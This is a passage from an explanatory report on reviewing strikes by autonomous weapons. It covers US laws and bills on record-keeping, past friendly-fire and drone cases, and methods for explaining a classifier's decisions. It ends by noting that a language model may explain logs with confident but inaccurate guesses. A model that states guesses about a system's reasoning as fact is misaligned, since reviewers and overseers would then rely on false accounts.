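American law does impose some firm duties, but they concern reports to Congress. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace them through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law:

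- The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Each report has to list the approved weapons and the dates of approval, as DefenseScoop (2024) described from the negotiated text.
- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

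Congress can learn from these documents that a drone exists and who approved it, but not what it did at a given minute of a mission. The waiver notice is still a useful model for handling secrecy, because it must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

### The American bills for fiscal 2027

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June 2026, comes closest to requiring logs. It would have the Secretary of Defense ensure that autonomous weapons and other military AI keep "records of relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are "sufficient to enable post-engagement review".

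For the invented mission, the bill's requirement would cover the scores, the rule that allowed an attack at 0.85, and any command from the supervisor. It does not mention the link status or the supervisor's screen, and it would cover the age of the intelligence only if someone regarded that as target selection data. The bill sets no retention period for these records and does not require protecting them from alteration. The review it provides for would check whether people could exercise responsibility over the use of force and whether the weapon followed legal and ethical principles. Data that satisfied this review might not be enough for an engineer to work out why a water truck scored 0.91.

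The clause also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a manufacturer could argue that a cheap drone has no room for more storage. That may be a reasonable objection to storing 224 gigabytes of images, but hardly to storing 24 megabytes of text.

Kelly's clause has gone further than most such bills. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence authorisation bill that includes substantial parts of his text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. It also has a section on a "functional bill of materials" for AI (U.S. Senate, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). In software, a bill of materials is a list of components, so this might help reviewers work out which model a drone was running.

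Most of the committee's language on autonomy follows a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 8 June, would require a "monitoring regime" before the Pentagon fields a weapon. The Pentagon's testing director would oversee the collection of system data after the initial operational tests. The data is meant to show whether a type of weapon still works as conditions and software change, but collecting it would not necessarily produce a record of any one attack. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration has asked Congress to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

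The U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed exempts unarmed platforms, as the directive does. It also exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, so many air defence batteries would fall outside these requirements.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the authorisation bill would instead require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could matter to reviewers if the new rules covered records, because a commander chooses the box and the minimum score during planning.

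None of these bills was law by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing dated 17 November, reports that the House passed its authorisation bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the authorisation and spending bills at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The bills expire if Congress does not pass a final text before 3 January 2027. The record-keeping clause might well come back after that, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

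### What Ukrainian crews keep

A government scheme gives Ukrainian drone crews a more immediate reason than legislation to keep records. Units earn points for hits they can confirm with video and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Crews also file digital mission reports through Mission Control, part of the DELTA battlefield management system, entering details such as the type of drone and its task.

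A video can prove that a drone hit a vehicle, and often what sort of vehicle it was. Someone outside the crew checks the video, which makes it harder for the crew to exaggerate. But a unit has little to gain from uploading a clip of a miss, a lost link or an attack that the crew called off in time, so anyone who judged the drones by the uploaded clips would conclude that they nearly always work. The mission reports can correct this if crews also file them for flights that hit nothing, because a reviewer can then count the failures as well as the successes.

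For the invented mission, a clip would show a truck exploding. If the picture was too poor to tell a water truck from a radar truck, the unit might receive points for the strike. The clip would not contain the score of 0.91, the lost-link setting or the model version. Those details hardly matter when a pilot steers the drone all the way to the target, since the pilot can explain the choice, but they matter much more when software takes over for the last part of the flight, as it apparently did in the Russian attack at Zaporizhzhia. A reviewer would then also need to know when the crew handed over control and which target they had marked, which a mission report could record in two extra fields.

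## Rebuilding the events when records conflict or are missing

Reviewers rarely have one log that covers a whole mission, so they usually have to combine the system's data with radio recordings, other units' logs and people's memories. These sources may disagree about what happened or when. The standard method is to build a timeline that gives each event's time and source and notes whether the time was recorded as the event happened or estimated afterwards.

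The best events to start with are those that two sources recorded separately, because reviewers can use them to align the clocks. In the invented mission, the drone's log records the impact at 13:09. If a second drone filmed the flash and its clock read 13:16, the reviewers should subtract seven seconds from every time in that video. They can then place events that only one person remembers between these shared events. When two sources conflict, the timeline should include both accounts, since the conflict may itself be a clue.

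Records of the same event can carry different dates if some use UTC and others use local time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, an American missile hit a British Tornado jet at 23:48 UTC on 22 March 2003, or 02:48 on 23 March local time, as it was returning to its base in Kuwait. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet just before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, when it was already 22 December on the ship. Reviewers who sorted the records of either event by date could separate entries made in the same minute.

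### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system automatically tracked aircraft and displayed their course, speed and altitude. It could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew did that, and the captain turned the firing key.

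A courier took the ship's data tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, where analysts found them nearly complete. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines the tapes with testimony and logs in a timeline of the 7 minutes and 8 seconds from the first radar contact to the impact. The timeline underlines events taken from the tapes and includes a note that the investigators had to estimate the times of some other events.

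The tapes and the crew disagreed about whether the airliner was climbing or descending:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft (tracking operator) |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft (combat system coordinator) |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft (air intercept controller) |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft (the same tracking operator) |
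| 8, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft (missile system supervisor) |

The tracking operator remembered the airliner descending 4,200 feet over a stretch in which it climbed 4,550 feet. He was sure of the last figure he remembered and told investigators that he could not get it out of his mind.

The tapes are almost certainly right on this point. They contain two separate measurements of the airliner's altitude, one from the ship's radar and one that the airliner transmitted, and both rose steadily. No other ship had data tapes, but crew members on USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also remembered the aircraft climbing.

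The investigators traced one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's fall towards the sea, when it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. He had apparently remembered the number correctly but attached it to the wrong moment. The ship's report that evening also gave 7,800 feet and descending, so anyone who read it before giving evidence could have picked up the figure there.

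This does not explain why the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports to the captain's team, began reporting that the aircraft was descending before the captain fired. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also thought the coordinator might have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and that others might have mistaken it for altitude. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently. All four were on the same voice circuit, so their matching accounts may be little stronger as evidence than a single account. Crowe concluded that nobody had satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

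Accounts also conflicted over the airliner's transponder code. A transponder is a radio that replies to a challenge signal with a code, which helps a ship tell friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft apart. Throughout the flight, the airliner replied only in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use, with the code 6760. But the ship's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

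The operator may well have seen a military reply. His device challenged aircraft at a set distance, which he had to change by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the military, and left the device set there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The device's readings did not always reach the ship's main system, so the reply could be missing from the tapes even if he saw it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* treats this mix-up as established, while the original investigators considered it plausible but could not verify the source of the signal.

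If this explanation is right, the tapes and the supervisor's account were both accurate, but about different aircraft. Reviewers who dismissed his account as a false memory would have missed a design problem. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into making the device follow the selected aircraft automatically.

Even these excellent tapes had a gap. The investigators knew what the radar had measured, but they could not extract data from the display system. They therefore could not determine what the captain and his two senior advisers had done at their consoles, and they knew only partly what the three had looked at.

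### Patriot batteries, 2003

On the Vincennes, the system had correct data and people drew the wrong conclusion from it. The crew of the American Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in March 2003, killing the aircraft's two crew members, decided to fire on the basis of a wrong classification by the system. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. Patriot's software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path.

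The most important evidence was the lack of a reply from the Tornado's transponder. It should have answered the battery's challenge, but the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found no evidence that it had answered any challenge during the flight. A log entry of "no reply" cannot by itself show whether the transponder had failed, the crew had loaded the wrong code, or the battery's own equipment was at fault. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had failed.

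The American and British inquiries broadly agreed on the facts but gave them different weight. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and was not negligent. The British inquiry counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists them, including the criteria for classifying a track as a missile, the rules of engagement, and the crew's training. If the procedures were at fault, a crew could follow them and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

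Another of the eight factors, "autonomous Patriot battery operation", means that the battery was working without voice or data links to its battalion headquarters, not that the software fired without a person's approval. Without those links, the battery may have found it harder to get the codes for another transponder mode, which could have helped it recognise the Tornado. Headquarters would also have lacked its own record of what the crew saw.

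The UK Ministry of Defence also says the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. The system's label for a target may be about to change when the crew fires, so reviewers need the label's history.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later examined Patriot's performance across the whole war. In a 2005 summary, it criticised the system's poor identification of friendly aircraft, a problem that had already appeared in exercises. It also found that batteries shared too little information with other forces and operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than skies full of friendly aircraft. An inquiry into the Tornado alone could establish that its transponder had failed, but showing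 that Patriot had a wider identification problem took evidence from several units and earlier exercises.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Some of the data on USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, was faulty. Reviewers there would have been wrong to believe the data whenever it conflicted with a witness, even though the Vincennes case may seem to support doing so.

The Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its crew shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier because they mistook it for an anti-ship missile. The two airmen ejected and survived. The Gettysburg fired a second missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. As on the Vincennes, Aegis tracked the aircraft, but people identified them and the captain decided to fire.

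TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, the data link American forces use to share aircraft positions. Its system for identifying friendly aircraft also had intermittent faults and sometimes displayed out-of-date information, but the crew on duty did not know it was failing.

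Out-of-date information is a particular problem for reviewers. A screen recording may show a friendly symbol at 23:50 even though the last reply from that aircraft arrived at 23:48. The recording would be accurate but would wrongly suggest that the ship had current information about the aircraft at 23:50. To detect this, reviewers need to know when the system received each piece of data as well as when it displayed it.

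Reviewers also have to determine whether a radar log shows no aircraft because none were there or because the radar wasn't searching that area. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was also having problems. An aircraft that first appears in the log two minutes before a ship fires on it may have been in the area for much longer.

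The investigation found that the crew had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire. A radio recording can prove that someone made a call, but not that anyone heard it. To judge whether someone heard it, reviewers would have to find out which circuits each person was listening to and how much other talk was on them. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times.

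The investigators examined the weeks before the shots and found facts that a timeline starting when the F/A-18 appeared on the radar would have left out. In the 45 days before the incident, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the carrier's group, and it had taken no part in planning that day's strike on the Houthis. Data links had been failing for weeks.

The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. In the part of its public statement that Janes quotes, the Navy attributes the error to too little joint training, weak backup from the crew and poor cohesion within the group, and doesn't mention the faulty equipment. Yet the Navy later found the same identification problem across its surface fleet, and has spent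 over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Commanders who read only the public statement might have retrained their crews and sailed with the same fault.

### Drone boats that collided

In August 2025, Reuters reported that two US Navy drone boats had collided the month before in a test off California. One boat stalled, and another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. These boats could steer themselves, so their errors could injure people even without a weapon.

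A source told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Reuters based its account on videos and unnamed sources, not on a published investigation, so the causes are less certain than those in the naval cases above.

If the source is right, a log from one company would not be enough to reconstruct the events. In a hypothetical case, the autonomy software logs "stop engine" at 14:02:10, but the boat's engine controller never logs the command. Each company could claim its own product had worked. Reviewers would need both logs on a common clock and a record of the connection between the two systems. They would also need the operator's commands, because a boat that starts moving under tow may be responding to a command that someone sent by mistake.

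Reviewers have a fair chance of recovering a damaged boat's logs, because the boat usually stays afloat or sinks where divers can reach it.

### Weapons that destroy their own records

A one-way attack drone destroys its onboard memory when it explodes at its target, leaving the unit that launched it with only the data it transmitted beforehand. Many of these drones switch to autonomous control when jamming cuts the radio link, so nobody receives data from them while the software is making its own choices.

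In the invented mission, the drone fired a weapon and kept its log. If it had been a one-way drone, the unit would have received the mission settings and the first entries for track 7, but nothing after 11:00. The last known score would have been 0.78, below the minimum of 0.85. The reviewers would have known that a water truck was destroyed, but their record would have had a gap of 2 minutes and 9 seconds.

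Several explanations would fit. The score for track 7 may have risen after the link failed, as it did in the full log. The drone may have dropped track 7 and found another truck, or it may have malfunctioned and hit the truck by accident. If track 7 had been parked, the location of the wreck would help show whether it was the truck that was hit. If track 7 was moving at 40 km/h, it could have travelled more than 1.4 km during the gap, most of the way across the search box, so the location alone would show little.

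These gaps also distort what a unit learns from many missions. In a made-up example, a unit makes 100 strikes and loses the link in 30 of them. If 10 per cent of those 30 strikes and 2 per cent of the other 70 hit the wrong target, the true error rate is 4.4 per cent. A reviewer who used only the missions with complete records would estimate about 2 per cent. That estimate is too low because the missing records come from the missions where no supervisor could intervene.

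Designers can reduce the loss but probably not eliminate it. A drone could send a short text message each time a score passes the minimum, perhaps relayed by another drone. A message of a few hundred bytes may get through when video can't, though strong jamming could block it too. A drone could also eject a small memory unit before impact, but this adds cost and weight, and someone would have to find the unit, possibly behind enemy lines. The cheapest precaution is to copy the software and settings before launch instead of after the mission, so that engineers can still test how the drone might have behaved.

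### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Investigators of the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had the drone's wreckage but not the attackers' orders or settings. From the wreckage, they inferred that software had chosen the target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded before reaching the tanks, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties.

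The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises evidence that The New York Times reported. Ukrainian specialists found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, modules costing a few hundred dollars that can run image-recognition software, in the wreckage of Russian drones. The drones had no antennas for remote control. Unencrypted data on a module included terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

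The evidence about the hardware is strong because Nvidia, which has no obvious reason to support the Ukrainian account, examined photographs and confirmed that they showed its product. But the module does not prove that software chose a target, because the same computer could be used only for navigation.

The missing antennas support the idea that nobody was steering. But *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without a radio link might be following a programmed route. An explosion can also destroy an antenna, so an intact drone is better evidence on this point than fragments.

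The code matters most because it suggests that the software could recognise propane tanks and attack them, but it is less clear which drone the code came from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) places the module and the readable software in "the wreckage", while The Insider mentions modules from other drones. According to Rzeczpospolita, the American reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, both containing the Nvidia computer. *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, quotes The New York Times as saying that wreckage "from this and other attacks" contained the computers. If the code came from another drone, investigators have to assume that the 6 July drone carried the same software.

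The evidence is weakest in linking what the software could do to what it did that day. The published accounts mention terrain images and code, but no record of which objects the drone detected in its final seconds. The point of impact is little help, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. Local officials said that other drones in the area had been aimed at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks, which could be explained either by software trained on such objects or by operators choosing petrol stations as targets.

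The drone therefore probably selected its own target, but this is not proven. Some coverage was more confident. Glavcom called the strike the first confirmed case of its kind, and the headline of Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) presents the drone's autonomy as a fact, though it attributes the claim to The New York Times. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said more cautiously that the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian system if the findings were confirmed.

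Drones that fail to explode are often the best source for an investigation like this, because their memory survives. They may not be typical, though. A drone may have failed because of a fault that also affected its software, or because it was an early version that the attackers later changed.

### Video, satellite images and witnesses

When a weapon's records are gone, video from a second drone is usually the best substitute. It can show whether the weapon flew straight to the truck or circled first, and whether other vehicles were nearby. A sharp turn towards the truck would make an accidental crash a less likely explanation. The video can't show the confidence score or the label, and a truck that looks obvious from the second drone's angle may have been hard to recognise from the weapon's. Reviewers should ask for the whole recording, because a clip that begins a few seconds before impact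 will leave out the search.

A satellite image covers a wide area but usually captures only one moment. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 cm across, so a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide would cover roughly 27 by 8 pixels. This is enough to tell it from a car, but perhaps not to tell a water truck from a radar truck with its antenna folded. Images taken before and after a strike show only that the damage happened between them. Older images may be more useful for judging the plan. If they regularly show trucks on the road through the search box, the unit could have known before launch that the drone was likely to meet civilian vehicles there.

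Witnesses can supply facts that no sensor recorded, such as who owned the truck, what it was carrying and whether it came along that road every morning. They are less reliable on exact times and on the order of events within a few seconds, as the Vincennes crew's memories showed. As with the crew, interviewers should take witnesses' accounts separately and before showing them any video. They should also ask what else was happening at the time. A villager who does not know when the truck exploded may remember that the call to prayer had just begun, which gives the reviewers a time they can check.

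## Finding out why the machine decided as it did

Even a log without gaps leaves out part of what a commander wants to know. In the invented mission, the log shows that the drone kept to its settings, but not why a water truck scored 0.91.

This classifier learned from labelled pictures, so it has no written rule, such as "has an antenna longer than 3 metres", that the drone could log as the reason for a decision. During training, a program adjusted a very large number of values, called weights, until the classifier labelled most of the pictures correctly. The classifier computes a score by combining those weights with the pixels of a new picture. Even if the drone recorded every step of this arithmetic, the record would not give reviewers a reason they could check, because few of the steps correspond to anything a person would call an antenna or a tank. Engineers therefore have to experiment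 on the software after the mission.

### Replay

In a replay, engineers run the recorded inputs through the same software again to see whether it decides the same way. For an exact replay they need:

- the same weights, from an archived copy of classifier 17
- the same inputs, meaning the original images in their original order, with the same mission settings
- the same starting state, because software that combines each picture with earlier ones may give a different score at 12:20 if the replay begins at 11:50 with an empty memory
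- the same random numbers, if the software uses any, which programs generate from a starting number called a seed

Even then, the result may differ slightly. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and chips that do many additions at once do not always combine them in the same order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image-generating software, shows that a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output on graphics chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same language model can also answer the same prompt differently on different graphics chips, because the software selects different calculation routines for each. Common AI software has settings meant to prevent such variation, but they cover only some operations, as *EigenAI* (2026)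 points out.

These differences are usually tiny. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on cheap single-board computers. On one of them, they changed only the backend, the software that does the arithmetic. The numerical output changed for all 1,000 pictures, but none of the labels did. On average, about 15 of the 23 binary digits they compared still agreed, a difference of roughly 3 parts in 100,000. That would turn a score of 0.91 into 0.90997. It would matter only for a vehicle whose score was almost exactly at the minimum of 0.85, where 0.85001 could drop below 0.85 and the drone would hold fire. Some pictures differed by much more than the average, so engineers should measure what is normal for their own system before they call a replay successful.

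When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted the classifier to 8-bit whole numbers, the outputs were identical on all four of their computers and with both backends. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, though some Intel-type chips cut off large intermediate sums and can still produce different outputs. An army could ask for this format when it buys a drone, if tests show that the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also found that when they selected a particular backend in one software package, it ran a different one without any warning. The drone should therefore log the backend that actually ran, not the one in its configuration file.

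If the drone is lost, engineers may have to replay the mission on a different chip. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions and got identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for the parts of the calculation they tested. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a graphics chip's results exactly on ordinary processors.

Suppose the engineers replay the images of the water truck and get 0.91 again. They can then largely rule out a temporary hardware fault, and the commander learns that sending a second drone of the same type would be no safer. If the replay gives 0.40 instead, the engineers check whether the drone was really running classifier 17 and whether its camera data was corrupted on the way to the classifier. In both cases, they still don't know what about the truck produced the high score.

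### Changing one input

To find that out, engineers can change one thing, run the software again and see whether the decision flips. These results are invented:

| Change | Score for "radar truck" | Does the drone fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | Yes |
| Filling pipe on top of the tank painted out | 0.52 | No |
| Patch of the same size painted out elsewhere on the tank | 0.90 | Yes |
| Truck's shadow removed | 0.89 | Yes |
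| Minimum score raised to 0.95 | 0.91 | No |
| Lost-link setting changed to "return home" | None after 11:00 | No |

The pipe lay flat along the top of the tank, and the classifier apparently responded to it as it would to a folded antenna. The second patch is a check, because a retouched picture looks unlike anything in the training data and the retouching alone might have lowered the score. Photographs of the same truck with the pipe removed would be better evidence.

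Three of the changes would each have prevented the strike, so the test does not single out one cause. The manufacturer could point to the lost-link setting and the crew could point to the pipe, and both would be right. The test also cannot show whether the supervisor would have called off the attack if the link had held, because rerunning the software does not reproduce the supervisor's decision.

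Engineers can also miss a cause by changing one thing at a time. If either the pipe or the shape of the cab was enough to produce a high score, removing only one would change little, and the engineers might wrongly rule out both. They would have to remove features in pairs, and ten features make 45 pairs. Somebody also has to think of the right features. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an expert reviewing a car accident asks what would have happened if the car had been slower, the pedestrian had been visible earlier or the road had been different. The paper warns that devising such questions is a heavy burden on the expert.

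*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that answers questions about what a program could or would have done in different circumstances, and tries it on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered a junction because the other car was signalling a right turn, but the other car went straight on. A car designed to drive carefully, one designed to ignore risk and one designed to cause crashes could all have made the same move. Two questions distinguish them. The first is whether a different turn signal could have made the car wait, and the answer is yes only for the careful design. The second is whether the car would still have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, in order to lure the other car in front of it. The answer to that is yes only for the crash-seeking design.

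The tool can check a whole range of inputs at once, such as every position of the other car between two points, but this takes far more computing than running a few trials. It also examines the entire program, including the code that prepares data for the classifier. If the drone's software swapped the red and blue values in each picture before the classifier received it, engineers who gave correct pictures directly to the classifier would miss the error.

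Applying the same test to a simplified model of an event is riskier. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) does this for the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In one version of its model, the crash still happens even when the safety driver tries to prevent it, so the driver does not count as a cause. But the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

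Some evidence suggests that seeing which changed inputs would have altered a system's decision helps people without technical training find its flaws. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with software that played the video game Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. When participants looked at altered screens that would have led the software to make a different move, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent.

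### Training examples and image maps

Engineers can also search the training data for the pictures that the classifier treats as most similar to the one from the strike. In the invented mission, the ten closest might all show radar trucks with folded antennas, and the training data might contain no water truck with a filling pipe. This would suggest a gap in the data but would not prove that the gap caused the error, because two pictures can be similar without one having influenced how the classifier treats the other. To test that, the manufacturer would have to add pictures of such water trucks, retrain the classifier and see whether the score falls. The unit probably cannot do even the search itself, since the manufacturer usually holds the training data.

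An image map, often called a saliency map, colours the parts of a picture that most affected the score. Engineers often make one by calculating how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A map of the water truck might highlight the top of the tank, which would help engineers decide what to paint out first. But it would not show whether the pipe's shape, colour or shadow made the difference.

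Some maps are misleading as well as incomplete. In a 2018 study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned. Several mapping methods then produced noticeably different maps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same maps as before. Those methods had mostly been tracing the outlines of objects in the picture. A map that outlines the truck can therefore look convincing without containing any information about the classifier.

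Maps may also do little to help people understand a system's decisions. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe an experiment in which 124 people watched software play a simple tank game and then wrote down how they thought it made decisions. People who saw only maps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Only people who saw both the maps and bars showing the rewards the software expected from each move did significantly better.

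### After-Action Review for AI

These methods mostly need engineers. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), the adaptation of the Army's review, is for people who know the task but not the software. Jonathan Dodge, Margaret Burnett and others at Oregon State University designed it for judging a machine that makes a series of decisions. As Dodge and colleagues set it out, a facilitator guides one assessor through seven steps:

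1. The facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the machine is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor predicts or describes what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the next decisions and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, then looks at the machine's explanation and thinks again.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the machine make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
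7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor sums up what they have learned.

The third step serves the same purpose as the crew's launch sheet because assessors must commit to a judgment before they see what the machine did.

So far the evidence comes from a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that the researchers built, in which two software players buy troops over as many as 40 rounds. The player under review looked two rounds ahead, and its explanation was a tree diagram of the moves it had considered and the results it predicted.

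In the first study, *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), 11 students with experience of such games but no training in AI went through the steps. Many said that the questions kept their thinking organised. But some felt certain that the software was following a long-term plan, which the diagram could not have shown because the software looked only two rounds ahead. People reviewing a drone's mission could make the same mistake if they saw it turn towards a village twice and concluded that it was searching for one.

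Dodge and colleagues reported that study again in 2021 and added a second with 22 students. All of them used AAR/AI, so neither study could show whether it worked better than an unstructured review. The second study compared two explanations. Eleven students saw the full tree, and the other eleven saw only its first level, without the predicted results. The full-tree group made 48 comments about the software's reasoning that drew on the explanation, nine of which reported faults or confusing explanations. The other group made 20 such comments, four of which reported these problems. Many students barely used the interactive diagram, though. Of the 21 whose screen recordings survived, ten only zoomed in and moved around it.

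Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) reported the controlled test in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They randomly assigned 65 game players, 33 to use AAR/AI and 32 to work without it. Both groups saw the same game and the same explanations, which contained ten known faults. In one fault, the software expected two soldiers of a certain kind to appear from a building that could produce only one.

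| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

The AAR/AI group did better on every fault, and the average share of faults its members found was about three times as high. The paper describes them as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of probabilities.

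Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong or repeated a fault they had already reported. Their task was also easier than a real review in some ways. They knew beforehand that the software would lose, and the researchers chose decisions that contained faults and exaggerated some of those faults to make them visible. The AAR/AI group also spent more time on the task, so some of its advantage may have come from looking longer.

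The procedure would be hard to apply to the water truck case, because a classifier has no tree of predicted moves for an assessor to check. It might suit the drone's route-planning software. An assessor with no training in AI could notice, for example, that the software predicted the drone would cross a ridge in an impossibly short time.

Later work has mostly added tools. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended AAR/AI to whole games, with a timeline that assessors first use to choose which decisions to examine. In their example, the software gave one purchase a 98.7 per cent chance of winning the game and an almost identical purchase with one soldier fewer a 0.5 per cent chance. Such a jump is a good clue to a fault, but the user in the example is imaginary, so it does not show that real users would find it. *ASQ-IT* (2023) lets people describe a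 situation and search for clips of how a machine behaved in it. Its study of fault-finding had only 13 participants, all with some training in AI.

In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), a paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gu, Siu and colleagues describe a review tool they built that plays video from a person and a software teammate side by side. A language model answers questions about what the teammate did. They proposed a user study but had not yet run it, and their tasks took place in Minecraft, a building game.

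### Whether explanations match the computation

The language model in the Lincoln Laboratory tool reads a timeline of events and a document describing the mission. It does not watch the video or examine the teammate's running software. It can report which rule the teammate was following if the timeline records it. But if a drone's log contains just a score of 0.91, a language model can only guess at the reason, and it may state that guess as confidently as a fact. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate.

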